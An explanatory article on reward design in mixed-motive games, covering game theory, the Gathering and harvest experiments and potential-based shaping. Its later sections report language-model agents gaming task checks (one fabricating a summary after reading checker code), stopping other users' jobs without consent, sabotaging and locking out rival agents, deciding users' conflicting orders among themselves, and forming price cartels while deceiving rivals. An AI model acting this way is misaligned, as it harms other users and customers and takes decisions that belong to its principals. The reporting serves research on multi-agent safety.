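# Reward design in mixed-motive games: how leaving out cooperation or penalties leads agents to harm each other

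## Games in which interests partly conflict, and what a reward rule does in them

In a mixed-motive game, two or more decision-makers affect one another's results, and their interests partly coincide and partly conflict. For example, two programs that draw on one computing budget would each do better with a larger share, but both lose if they cancel each other's work. Researchers in artificial intelligence study these games because the agents they build act on a reward rule, a function written by a person that gives each agent its score. If the rule counts only what an agent gets for itself, and leaves out both cooperation and the harm the agent does to others, agents that follow it well can hurt one another, and often themselves.

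In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player.

The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the mixed-motive game its name. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) plotted each outcome of a two-player game as a point, with one player's payoff on each axis. In a game of pure conflict, such as chess, all the points lie on a line that slopes down, because any outcome that is better for one player is worse for the other. In a game of pure common interest, the line slopes up, as when two people whose telephone call has dropped want only to reconnect. In a mixed-motive game, the players agree about which outcome is better in at least one pair of outcomes and disagree in at least one other. The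 word "mixed" describes the relation between the players, who are both partners and rivals, though each may be clear about what it wants.

Schelling cautioned that a game between partners with wholly common interests becomes a mixed one if one partner can sabotage the joint project and threatens to do so unless the other pays, because the payment is then a possible outcome too. Whether interests conflict therefore depends on everything the players can do, including acts nobody considered when describing the task. The committee for the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics, which Schelling shared with Robert Aumann, credited him in its background paper with observing that almost all decisions among several people mix common and conflicting interests.

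### The harvester game

Two machines pick fruit in the same orchard, and each receives a reward equal to the number of crates it brings in. A machine can cooperate by keeping to its own rows of trees, or defect by blocking the other machine's path and picking from the whole orchard. If both cooperate, each brings in 3 crates. If only one defects, it brings in 4 and the other brings in none. If both defect, they spend most of the day in each other's way and bring in 1 crate each. In the table of this harvester game, the first payoff in each cell belongs to the machine that chooses the table's row.

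| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses these same numbers for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game of this type.

If the other machine cooperates, a machine gets 3 crates by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If the other defects, it gets nothing by cooperating and 1 crate by defecting. Defecting is one crate better either way, so defection strictly dominates cooperation, in the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Both machines face the same payoffs, so both defect, and they finish with 1 crate each when they could have had 3. To make this choice, each machine needs to know only its own payoffs, not how the other reasons.

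Whatever the other machine does, a machine that switches from cooperating to defecting gains 1 crate and reduces the other's haul by 3. Economists call the other machine's loss an externality, meaning an effect of one agent's act on others that its own reward does not count. The orchard yields 6 crates in total when both cooperate, 4 when one defects and 2 when both do.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. An equilibrium need not be good for any player. John Nash introduced the idea in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), which proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random among their strategies. In the harvester game, we can find it by checking each cell. If both machines cooperate, either one gains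 a crate by switching to defection. If only one defects, the other gains a crate by defecting too. If both defect, a machine that switches alone drops from 1 crate to none.

The harvester game is a social dilemma. Leibo and colleagues define social dilemmas using four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, and S (sucker) for cooperating with a defector. A two-player game is a social dilemma when it meets the first three conditions below and at least one of the last two.

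| Condition | Harvester game | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| R > P | 3 > 1 | Cooperating together beats defecting together |
| R > S | 3 > 0 | Cooperating together beats being the victim |
| 2R > T + S | 6 > 4 | Steady cooperation beats taking turns as defector and victim |
| Greed: T > R | 4 > 3 | Exploiting a cooperator beats cooperating with it |
| Fear: P > S | 1 > 0 | Against a defector, defecting beats cooperating |

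Greed and fear here mean differences between payoffs. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a paper on cooperation among organisations, uses the words strictly in this sense, without implying emotion. The Prisoner's Dilemma contains both. Chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for each player, contains only greed. The Stag Hunt, in which each hunter does best when both hold out for the larger prey, contains only fear.

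The difference matters when editing a reward rule. If the designer of the orchard machines cuts the payoff of a lone defector from 4 to 2 and changes nothing else, greed is gone and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. But a machine that expects the other to defect still does better by defecting, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium too. If two machines start out blocking each other, neither gains by stopping alone.

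### Games played over time

Actual harvesting is a long run of small movements, and a turn to the left is neither cooperative nor hostile in itself. A Markov game represents this. It has a set of states (where the machines stand, which trees bear fruit), a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and everybody's actions, and a reward function for each player. A player follows a policy, which assigns probabilities to actions on the basis of what the player observes. The value of the players' policies to player i is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

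V_i = E[ r_i(0) + γ r_i(1) + γ² r_i(2) + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, the default in Leibo and colleagues' experiments, a crate that arrives a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 times as much as one that arrives now.

In such a game, cooperation is a property of a whole policy and usually a matter of degree. Leibo and colleagues therefore pick a measurable trait, such as how often a policy attacks, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the higher one count as defecting, and those in between count as neither. They then play cooperative and defecting policies against each other and enter the long-term payoffs in a table like the one for the harvester game. A Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if the table satisfies the inequalities above from at least some of the game's states.

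Whether a game counts as a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the trait and thresholds the researcher chooses, and the payoff table leaves out much of the game. Leibo and colleagues built two games whose tables were both Prisoner's Dilemmas, and found a factor that encouraged cooperation in one but discouraged it in the other. Knowing that a game is a Prisoner's Dilemma therefore does not tell a designer whether a change will make agents more or less cooperative.

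Repetition also weakens the argument for defecting. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, of the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play a game of this type a hundred times, and the players did not defect throughout. In comments on the experiment, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash drew attention to games with no fixed last round. Suppose that after each day the harvesters meet again with probability δ, and that each will cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. Continued cooperation is worth 3/(1−δ) crates to a machine, while defecting today is worth 4 + δ/(1−δ), so cooperation is at least as good when δ is one third or more. Constant defection by both machines is still an equilibrium, though, so repetition does not guarantee cooperation.

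### Aim, reward rule and stated goal

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to get a policy out of a reward rule. The agent observes the state, acts and receives a reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. In Q-learning, one of the methods that Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, describe, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-term reward for taking action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate part of the way, by a fraction α, towards the reward r just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′:

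Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The formula measures success only by the agent's own reward, r. Another agent's loss counts only if it changes r, now or later.

Discussions of badly behaved agents often confuse the designer's aim, the reward rule and the stated goal. The designer's aim is the outcome that the rule's writer wanted, which in the orchard is presumably as much fruit as possible from both machines together. The reward rule is the formula used in training, here a count of each machine's own crates, and it may capture only part of the aim. The stated goal is an instruction, such as "bring in as much fruit as you can", that a user gives to a language-model agent (a general-purpose language model that acts through tools or messages). The instruction does not change the model's parameters, and the model's response depends on dispositions from earlier training,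 under reward rules that the user has probably never seen.

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on the specified measure without achieving the outcome the designer wanted. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a simulated robot arm that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. The agent was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it earned the reward by flipping the block over instead of stacking it.

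Language-model agents do something similar with stated tasks. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) told models that a loose automatic check would look for a correctly formatted answer to every item in a set, and left one item's description file empty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarise was missing, read the checking code and made up a summary. The paper distinguishes such gaming in use from gaming a reward during training, but its results connect the two. In four pairs of openly available models, the version with further reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks gamed its instructions 32% to 170% more often than its predecessor. Telling models not to exploit particular features of the task reduced the gaming but did not end it. Among newer models, rates range from 0.8% for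 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives these figures, which come from the security company Gray Swan and date from December 2026.

### Several learners at once

When a single learner in a stable environment learns successfully, its reward rises, even if the reward rule is a bad one. When two learners adapt to each other, their rewards can fall. Suppose both harvesters begin by choosing at random, so that the four outcomes are equally likely and each machine averages (3 + 0 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2 crates. If the other machine cooperates with probability q, cooperating brings 3q crates on average and defecting brings 4q + (1 − q), or 3q + 1. Defecting brings one more crate at every value of q, so both learners drift towards it, q falls, and each machine's average reward drops from 2 crates to 1, even though both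 correctly estimated which action would bring more.

A lone defector fits the definition of specification gaming because it gets the highest available score while the orchard's total falls. When both machines defect, neither scores well even under its own reward rule, which makes this a different failure from the flipped block.

Du and colleagues call the underlying difficulty non-stationarity: as the other agents learn, the environment that each agent faces keeps changing. An agent's best action depends on what the others do, and a habit that is sensible for one agent can be very harmful when all of them have it. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of one language model choose between two identical roads every day. A trip on a road taken by n agents lasts 20 + 80n/50 minutes, so an even split gives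 everyone a 60-minute trip. It makes sense for one driver in steady traffic to leave the road that was slow yesterday. In one run, though, all 29 agents on the slower road left it while 19 of the 21 on the other road stayed, so 48 shared one road the next day. Across runs the crowd swung back and forth like this, and the average trip took 96 minutes, compared with about 61 if each agent had tossed a coin.

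The experiment also shows that real agents may settle on a worse outcome than a Nash equilibrium, in which no self-interested player has reason to switch. Ezaki and colleagues added a daily message that named the emptier road and warned that many drivers might switch to it. About 96% of the agents then used the same crowded road, round after round, although at a split of 47 to 3 any driver on it could have cut the trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. Groups of people who saw the same message stayed close to an even split.

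### Sabotage and its two sources

The drivers in that game lengthen one another's trips, but no driver picks a road in order to slow the others. As a working definition, sabotage is an act chosen because it lowers another agent's result or ability to act, so the drivers' harmful side effects do not qualify. A harvester that blocks its neighbour to have the orchard to itself does commit sabotage, since the harm is its means of getting the fruit. Some cases are hard to classify because an agent's reasons can seldom be observed.

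Scarcity can cause sabotage even when the reward rule doesn't mention harm, because harming another agent leaves the actor more of a good that both want. In Gathering, an apple-collecting game by Leibo and colleagues, knocking out a rival earns no reward in itself, so the only possible motive is the apples. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) describes a present-day version with language-model agents. Each agent ran jobs for its own user on a shared overnight budget too small for all of them, and had a tool that could also stop other users' jobs. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT and Alibaba's Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per episode, and Claude Opus 5 never did.

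Episodes with those takeovers usually produced more total value than episodes of the same scenario without them, perhaps because some of the stopped jobs mattered little. Restraint alone did not produce a good result, since teams of Opus 5 agents reached 30% of the best achievable value, while a single Opus 5 agent that served every user reached 64%. A reward rule can fix sabotage or waste without fixing the other.

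The other source of a motive to harm is a reward that compares agents. Suppose a harvester can jam its neighbour's conveyor, which makes the harvester lose half a crate and the neighbour lose two. If the harvester's reward is its own crates, jamming lowers that reward by 0.5, so it has no reason to do it. If its reward is its own crates minus the neighbour's, jamming raises the reward by 1.5. More fruit on the trees would weaken the motive that comes from scarcity but not this one, because the harvester gains from its neighbour's loss even when it picks nothing extra.

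## Reward rules that say nothing about other agents

A reward rule leaves out other agents if an agent's score depends only on its own results. For example, a harvester rewarded only for its own crates would jam its neighbour's conveyor if jamming brought in an extra crate, but would have no reason to if jamming lost it half a crate. The harm to the neighbour doesn't affect its reward in either case.

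Suppose an act gains an agent g but loses it c, and also causes another agent to lose L. If the reward rule leaves out other agents, the agent does best to act whenever g > c, regardless of L. In the harvester game, blocking gains the blocker 1 crate and loses its neighbour 3, but the blocker's calculation would be the same if the neighbour lost 300. If the rule instead rewards harm, for example by scoring an agent on its own crates minus its neighbour's, the condition becomes g + L > c, and a harmful act can increase the agent's reward even when g is zero. A rule that leaves out other agents neither rewards nor penalises harm. It doesn't reward help either, so an agent will not give up one crate to bring its neighbour ten unless some of the benefit returns to it later.

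### Gathering

In 2017 Leibo and colleagues used a game called Gathering to test whether agents would learn to fight over scarce apples. Two players move around a grid collecting apples, which are worth 1 each and grow back after a fixed number of steps. Each player can fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a set time. Neither player's reward changes when a hit lands.

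Each agent used Q-learning, with a small neural network in place of a table of estimates. The agents treated each other as part of the environment and did not reason about what the other might want or learn. Training lasted 40 million steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps.

The researchers varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a player stayed out after being hit. They measured aggression as how often agents fired while both players were in the game. Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or players stayed out longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed the rate of firing, it nearly always raised it.

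The researchers then drew up a payoff table for each combination of settings, using policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals as the cooperators, and policies trained with scarce apples and long removals as the defectors. Most of the tables that met the conditions for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed arises because a player can remove its rival and take every apple. Fear arises because a peaceful player who meets an aggressive one never gets any apples, while two aggressive players tend to take turns removing each other, so each has some time alone with the apples.

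### Patience and network size

Agents with a higher discount factor, meaning more patient ones, fired more. Chasing and aiming take time away from picking apples, and the benefit comes only after the rival has gone. With a discount factor of 0.99, an apple 25 steps away is worth 0.78 of an apple now, but with a factor of 0.9 it is worth only 0.07. In the repeated harvester game, patience makes cooperation possible because a patient machine has more to lose from a lasting conflict, but in Gathering, patience led agents to learn to attack. Even patient agents did not learn to attack when apples grew back faster than one player could collect them, because removing the rival gained them nothing.

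Agents with larger networks also fired more. Picking apples hardly depends on the rival's position, but hitting a moving rival does, and small networks have trouble learning to do it. Agents with smaller networks therefore probably fired less partly because they couldn't aim well. A larger store of past experience reduced firing, apparently because the extra practice helped agents dodge the beam more than it helped them aim.

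In Wolfpack, the same paper's second game, the reward does depend on a partner. Two wolves chase a prey, and when one touches it, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The bonus reflects the game's premise that two wolves can guard the carcass from scavengers better than one. The wolves captured the prey together more often as the bonus and the distance increased. Some met first and then hunted as a pair, while others found the prey and waited for their partner to arrive.

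In Wolfpack, larger networks made agents more cooperative. Timing a joint capture is harder to learn than hunting alone, so the extra capacity went into cooperation. A more capable agent is thus better at learning whatever difficult behaviour the reward rule makes worthwhile, which was shooting in one game and teamwork in the other, rather than more aggressive or cooperative in general. But the two games differ in much more than the bonus, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the reward rule. The bonus also did not remove the conflict. Depending on the settings, Wolfpack's payoff tables included Prisoner's Dilemmas, Chicken and Stag Hunts, and patient agents defected more readily in this game as well.

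Researchers still use Gathering as a test. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a paper on policies produced by language models, uses a version with about 120 places for apples, in which a removed player stays out for 25 steps. It notes that aggression in this version wastes time and lowers the players' total welfare.

### A stock that can run out

Apples in Gathering grow back on a timer, however many the players pick. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) instead makes regrowth depend on how many apples the agents leave. In its harvest game, an empty spot with more than four apples nearby has a 10% chance per step of growing a new one. The chance is 5% with three or four apples nearby, 1% with one or two, and zero with none until the episode ends. One hit from a beam removes a player for 25 steps, and again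 the hit changes nobody's reward.

An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest apples almost optimally without exhausting the stock, so rewarding an agent for its own apples is not enough to cause depletion. An agent that overpicks alone bears the whole loss of future apples, but in a group most of that loss falls on others.

The groups went through three phases. For about 900 episodes the agents wandered, picked the apples they found and learned not to use the beam, and the harvest stayed near its eventual maximum. Then they became so good at picking that, at the worst point, they stripped the orchard about halfway through each episode and collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. From around episode 1,500 they learned that removing a rival when apples were scarce left more for themselves. Over time they also used the beam when apples were more and more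 plentiful, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

The fighting helped because it reduced the number of agents picking apples. Some agents were always out of the game, so the apples had time to grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably. This result is a problem for judging a reward rule by total output, because here sabotage raised output.

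Some agents also benefited more than others. When only one agent in twelve could use the beam, it drove the others out of one territory, kept the stock there healthy and earned more than they did, while the others exhausted most of the rest of the map. When all twelve could use it, walls with a single entrance made it easier to exclude others and made the results more unequal. On one map with a richer corner, the first agent to learn exclusion kept its lead permanently.

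Perolat and colleagues also estimated what agents earned when they used the beam and when they didn't. Early in training, each agent that gave up the beam lowered the returns of all the others. By episode 3,000, an agent earned more with the beam than without it, however many others had given it up, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to use it. Yet the group's average return was highest when seven players did not use it. Some exclusion protected the orchard, but the agents' incentives led them to exclude each other more than was good for them.

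Recent work confirms the collapse but not the recovery. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) trained groups of ten agents in a reimplementation of the harvest game, with a beam available and reward only for their own apples. The average return peaked near 67 apples early in training, then fell to about 50. Agents also stripped the orchard earlier and earlier, with the average step at which they collected apples falling from about 480 to 260. Training ran beyond 5,000 episodes, long past the point where the 2017 agents began to recover, but Wu reports no upturn. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the maps differ and the newer agents see only five squares around them, while the older ones saw twenty squares ahead. But a designer can't count on agents' attacks to protect a shared stock. When Wu added each agent's reputation among the others to its reward, the average return rose above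 110 apples, so the agents were capable of collecting far more than they had when rewarded only for their own apples. Language models show the same weakness. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested teams of each of eight recent models, and all of them exhausted a similar orchard when every agent saw only its own score.

### Why hints do not change the equilibria

A designer who sees agents strip an orchard may keep the reward rule and add hints, such as a little extra reward whenever the trees are fuller. This is called reward shaping, and designers usually use it to speed up learning in tasks where the real reward comes late. Careless hints create new problems. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) cites a simulated bicycle that earned reward for moving towards its goal and learned to ride in small circles, and a football robot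 that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to vibrate beside it.

Potential-based shaping prevents such tricks. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. When the game moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. Over the first three steps, the extra rewards add up to

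[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

In the discounted sum of the shaping rewards, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Over T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term approaches zero as T grows. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which is fixed before any agent acts.

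Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based reward shaping leaves a single agent's best policies unchanged. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) extended the result to Markov games with any number of players, whose interests may conflict partly or completely. They proved that the shaped game has the same Nash equilibria as the original, even if each player has its own potential.

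With the other players' policies held fixed, shaping subtracts the same number, Φ(s₀), from a player's expected return, whichever policy that player follows. A policy that was at least as good as every alternative before shaping therefore still is. Lu and colleagues carry out the argument state by state and find that a player's equilibrium value in any state s falls by Φ(s).

### A hint in the orchard

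Suppose the two harvesters meet every day, with γ = 0.9. The state is "peace" on the first day and after any day on which both cooperated, and "feud" otherwise. A designer who wants cooperation sets Φ(peace) = 10 and Φ(feud) = 0. The extra reward is then 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 for a day that preserves peace, −10 for a day that breaks it, +9 for a day that restores it and 0 for a day that continues a feud.

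This apparent fine does not deter defection when rewards are totalled over the long run, discounted at 0.9. It looks heavy because, on the first day, a machine that cooperates with a cooperator now receives 3 − 1 = 2, while one that defects against it receives 4 − 10 = −6.

| What the machine and its neighbour do | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate every day | 30 | 20 |
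| Both defect every day | 10 | 0 |
| It defects every day, the neighbour always cooperates | 40 | 30 |
| It cooperates every day, the neighbour always defects | 0 | −10 |
| It defects every day, the neighbour cooperates until betrayed, then defects for good | 13 | 3 |

The hint lowers every total by 10, the potential of the starting state, so constant defection still beats cooperation by 10 against a neighbour that always cooperates. The defector loses 10 once, on the first day. A machine that keeps the peace loses 1 every day, and those losses, discounted over an endless future, also total 10. A machine that breaks the peace and restores it the next day receives extra rewards of −10 + 0.9 × 9 = −1.9, the same as for two days of unbroken peace. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, as it was before the hint.

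A potential that counts the apples on the trees in the harvest game would penalize agents at the moment they pick an apple, but it too would leave every equilibrium in place, including any in which agents strip the orchard or drive one another out.

Lu and colleagues also prove the theorem's converse, that any extra reward without the potential-based form changes the equilibria of some game. They prove it by constructing a game with three states. They do not show that such a reward changes the equilibria of every game, or that the changes are improvements. But a designer who wants to remove a bad equilibrium has to change the agents' objectives, for instance by lowering their rewards when results are unequal, as later experiments with the harvest game did.

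The guarantee can also fail when the season has a last day, as Forbes and colleagues explain. The leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) then no longer shrinks to zero, and it depends on the final state, which the agents can influence. Suppose the orchard operates for a single day. With the potentials above, two cooperating machines get 2 each and a lone defector gets −6. Cooperation scores higher because the leftover term adds 9 crates for ending the season at peace, which is a new reward and not a hint. The standard remedy is to set the potential to zero when the game ends. Cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 3 − 10 = −7, defecting against it is worth 4 − 10 = −6, and defection is again one crate better.

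### What hints can change

Shaping can still affect how fast agents learn and which equilibrium they reach. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that a shaped Q-learner behaves exactly like an unshaped one whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s) in each state s. Experience later corrects these initial estimates.

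Suppose a harvester starts with all its estimates at zero. On the first day, if its neighbour cooperates, defecting moves its estimate for defection towards 4 and cooperating moves its estimate for cooperation towards 3, so defection looks better. If its estimates instead start at 10 in peace and 0 in a feud, cooperation looks better. Defection leads to a feud, so its estimate moves towards 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 4, while cooperation keeps the peace, so its estimate moves towards 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. If the neighbour also cooperates, both may settle into cooperating in peace and defecting in a feud. Those policies were already an equilibrium without the new starting estimates, but the learners might never have found them. The new estimates don't help if the neighbour defects from the start, because cooperation then earns nothing and still leads to a feud.

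Devlin and Kudenko also found in experiments that shaping changed what agents explored and, through that, the joint policy they ended up with. They cite earlier work in which shaping made a better equilibrium more likely. The effect depends on how good the designer's guess is. *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) warns that a potential fixed in advance can lead agents to a worse equilibrium, and proposes optimising the potential for the result it produces. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that noisy independent learners, left to themselves, tend towards the equilibrium that is safer when the others are unpredictable, even if another would give everyone a higher reward.

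All this assumes that a good equilibrium exists. The repeated harvester game has one if the machines give enough weight to rewards on later days. If they play only once, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and no choice of potential adds another.

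## Goals in words that leave other agents out

A language-model agent usually enters a game without having trained in it, so it must work out what the user wants from the stated goal. An instruction to bring in fruit leaves out the neighbouring harvester, as does a reward that counts only the agent's own crates, but the effect of the omission is less predictable with an instruction.

A harvester that learns from scratch, rewarded only for its own crates, ignores its neighbour's loss. A language model has already learned from a great deal of human writing, much of it about fairness, theft and keeping one's word, and its developer has trained it further in how to behave. Suppose this training makes it reluctant to block a neighbour, and the reluctance is equivalent to losing n crates. The model then blocks only if g > c + n, where g is what it gains by blocking and c is what it gives up. In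 the harvester game, blocking brings one crate more than cooperating, so an n above 1 is enough to stop it from blocking. But the user who writes the instruction doesn't set n and seldom knows how large it is. The reluctance may also weaken if the model concludes that the neighbour is hostile or that the orchard isn't real.

People leave most of their wishes out of their instructions and expect the listener to infer them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives the example of a person who asks for new shoes without stating a size or budget. An agent that reads the request literally may ignore both.

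A vague goal can also suit the person who gives it. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) compared people who acted for themselves with people who could leave the cheating to a machine. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the same title reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, who cheated more when they could delegate, especially if they only had to set a broad goal. When people asked for outright cheating, language models complied far more often than human agents did. Task-specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not end it. A direct request can thus override a model's learned norms, so those norms may not make up for a limit missing from its instructions.

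### One program, three languages

Anthropic's researchers gave three copies of one Claude model the job of rewriting the same program, which ran on a shared machine, but named a different programming language to each copy. No copy knew at the start that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and each model went through 120 episodes. (Sonnet, Opus, Fable and Mythos are lines of Claude models, and within a line a higher number means a newer release.)

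All the models soon treated the other agents' changes as deliberate obstruction and retaliated. Although nobody had told them to harm anyone, they interfered with rivals' work, disguised their own actions and, in many episodes, shut the other agents out of the shared machine.

The researchers sorted the episodes by how the conflict ended. In a truce, all three agents agreed on a way out. In an ending by force, one agent locked out the others, and in an ending by passivity, all but one gave up. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

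A literal reading of the instruction partly explains why the agents refuse to yield. The program can end up in only one language, so at least two of the three tasks must fail. An agent that cares only about its own migration gets nothing whether it yields or fights forever, so it has no reason to yield. If it also assumes that its user wants a working program, which the instruction leaves out, then yielding is better than endless conflict, as in the game of Chicken.

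Considering the wider aim did not always lead agents to make peace. One agent running Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, recognised that locking out its rivals would be very aggressive and might harm real colleagues. It weighed this against the risk that the fight could go on indefinitely and leave the system unusable, so its concern for the wider aim became a reason to use force.

Agents that made a truce had recognised that the others were following their own instructions. In many of these episodes, they left apologies alongside the code, removed what they had planted and asked a human to decide. But the 98% figure describes how episodes ended, and some of the Mythos truces came only after one agent had locked the others out and then let them back in. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can resort to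 force more quickly.

Agents can also reach a truce that leaves their users out. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a tournament and give the program to the language that performed best. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two gave up the tasks their users had set them. This ended the fighting, but the agents had resolved their users' conflicting orders among themselves, when that decision belonged to the users.

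### A flooded queue

Agents can ruin a shared resource without fighting over it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They began submitting requests automatically, about 30 times a second, to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

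Repeating a request does little harm on a quiet system, but here every agent did it at once. The resulting flood of requests doesn't fit the working definition of sabotage, because each agent was trying to get its own jobs accepted and the delay to the others was an externality.

Copies of one model are especially prone to this because they tend to make the same choice from the same information. When 30 agents began building a game together, 18 of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with messages, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at once. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more because they will have different histories and come from different developers. Anthropic suggests a common forum where agents can agree on rules, though whether the forum works depends on the agents' instructions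 and on how willing the model is to collaborate.

### Vending machines side by side

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests how well a model can run a business. The model starts with $500 and operates a vending machine for one simulated year. It looks for suppliers, haggles by email, sets prices and answers complaints. Under its instructions, profit is the primary goal and only its final bank balance will count. In the 2026 runs, the instructions also included a direction to "do whatever it takes" to maximise that balance.

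The Arena version puts several models' machines at one location. The models can write to, trade with and pay one another, but each has its own score. They all benefit from keeping prices high, but they compete for customers.

People could disagree about how much "whatever it takes" permits. The vending instructions don't establish that lying is allowed, unlike a board game about deception, where all the players have agreed to it. An employee who heard the phrase from a manager would not normally think it covered fraud. Still, it pushes a model harder towards profit than a plain request to run the business well, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the model's own dispositions.

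Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel in the Arena that raised bottled water to $3. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied this months later in simulated time, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. The bad advice is closer to sabotage than the cartel is, because raising rivals' costs helped Opus 4.6 only by weakening them, whereas cartel members raise one another's profits at customers' expense.

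In July, Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The agents knew their rivals were AIs, but human names concealed which model was which. They could send complaints to a management address, but every complaint got the same automatic reply and no one ever intervened.

GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks bought at $1.50. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight and that Opus 5 matched the new price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then asked management to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

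Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) explains that customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so undercutting by a cent was enough. Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day. If three sellers all charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and makes 30 × $0.65 = $19.50. If one drops to $2.14, it sells all 90 and makes 90 × $0.64 = $57.60, while the others make nothing. If all three charge $2.14, each makes $19.20 and can again gain by going a cent lower. A seller that cares only about its balance therefore has reason both to propose the pact and to break it.

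Opus 5 broke 11 agreements across all the games, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, describes how Opus 5 offered to end a price war while planning in its private reasoning to keep undercutting on the most profitable goods. It also abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and concealed this for a week. Although its task was to run one machine, it became a wholesaler and offered rivals discounts if they let it dictate their retail prices. It turned down a price floor because the deal might violate the Sherman Act, the American law against cartels, but it also proposed that the sellers divide the products among themselves, which the same law can prohibit.

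### Which test the record came from

Some press reports confuse the Arena with the single-agent test. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes Opus 5's record of $11,182 to a year of "competitive" operation, and TechFeed cites an article whose headline says Opus 5 colluded with its rivals to win. On Andon Labs' leaderboard, $11,182 is Opus 5's average over five single-agent runs. GPT-5.6 Sol came first in the July Arena games.

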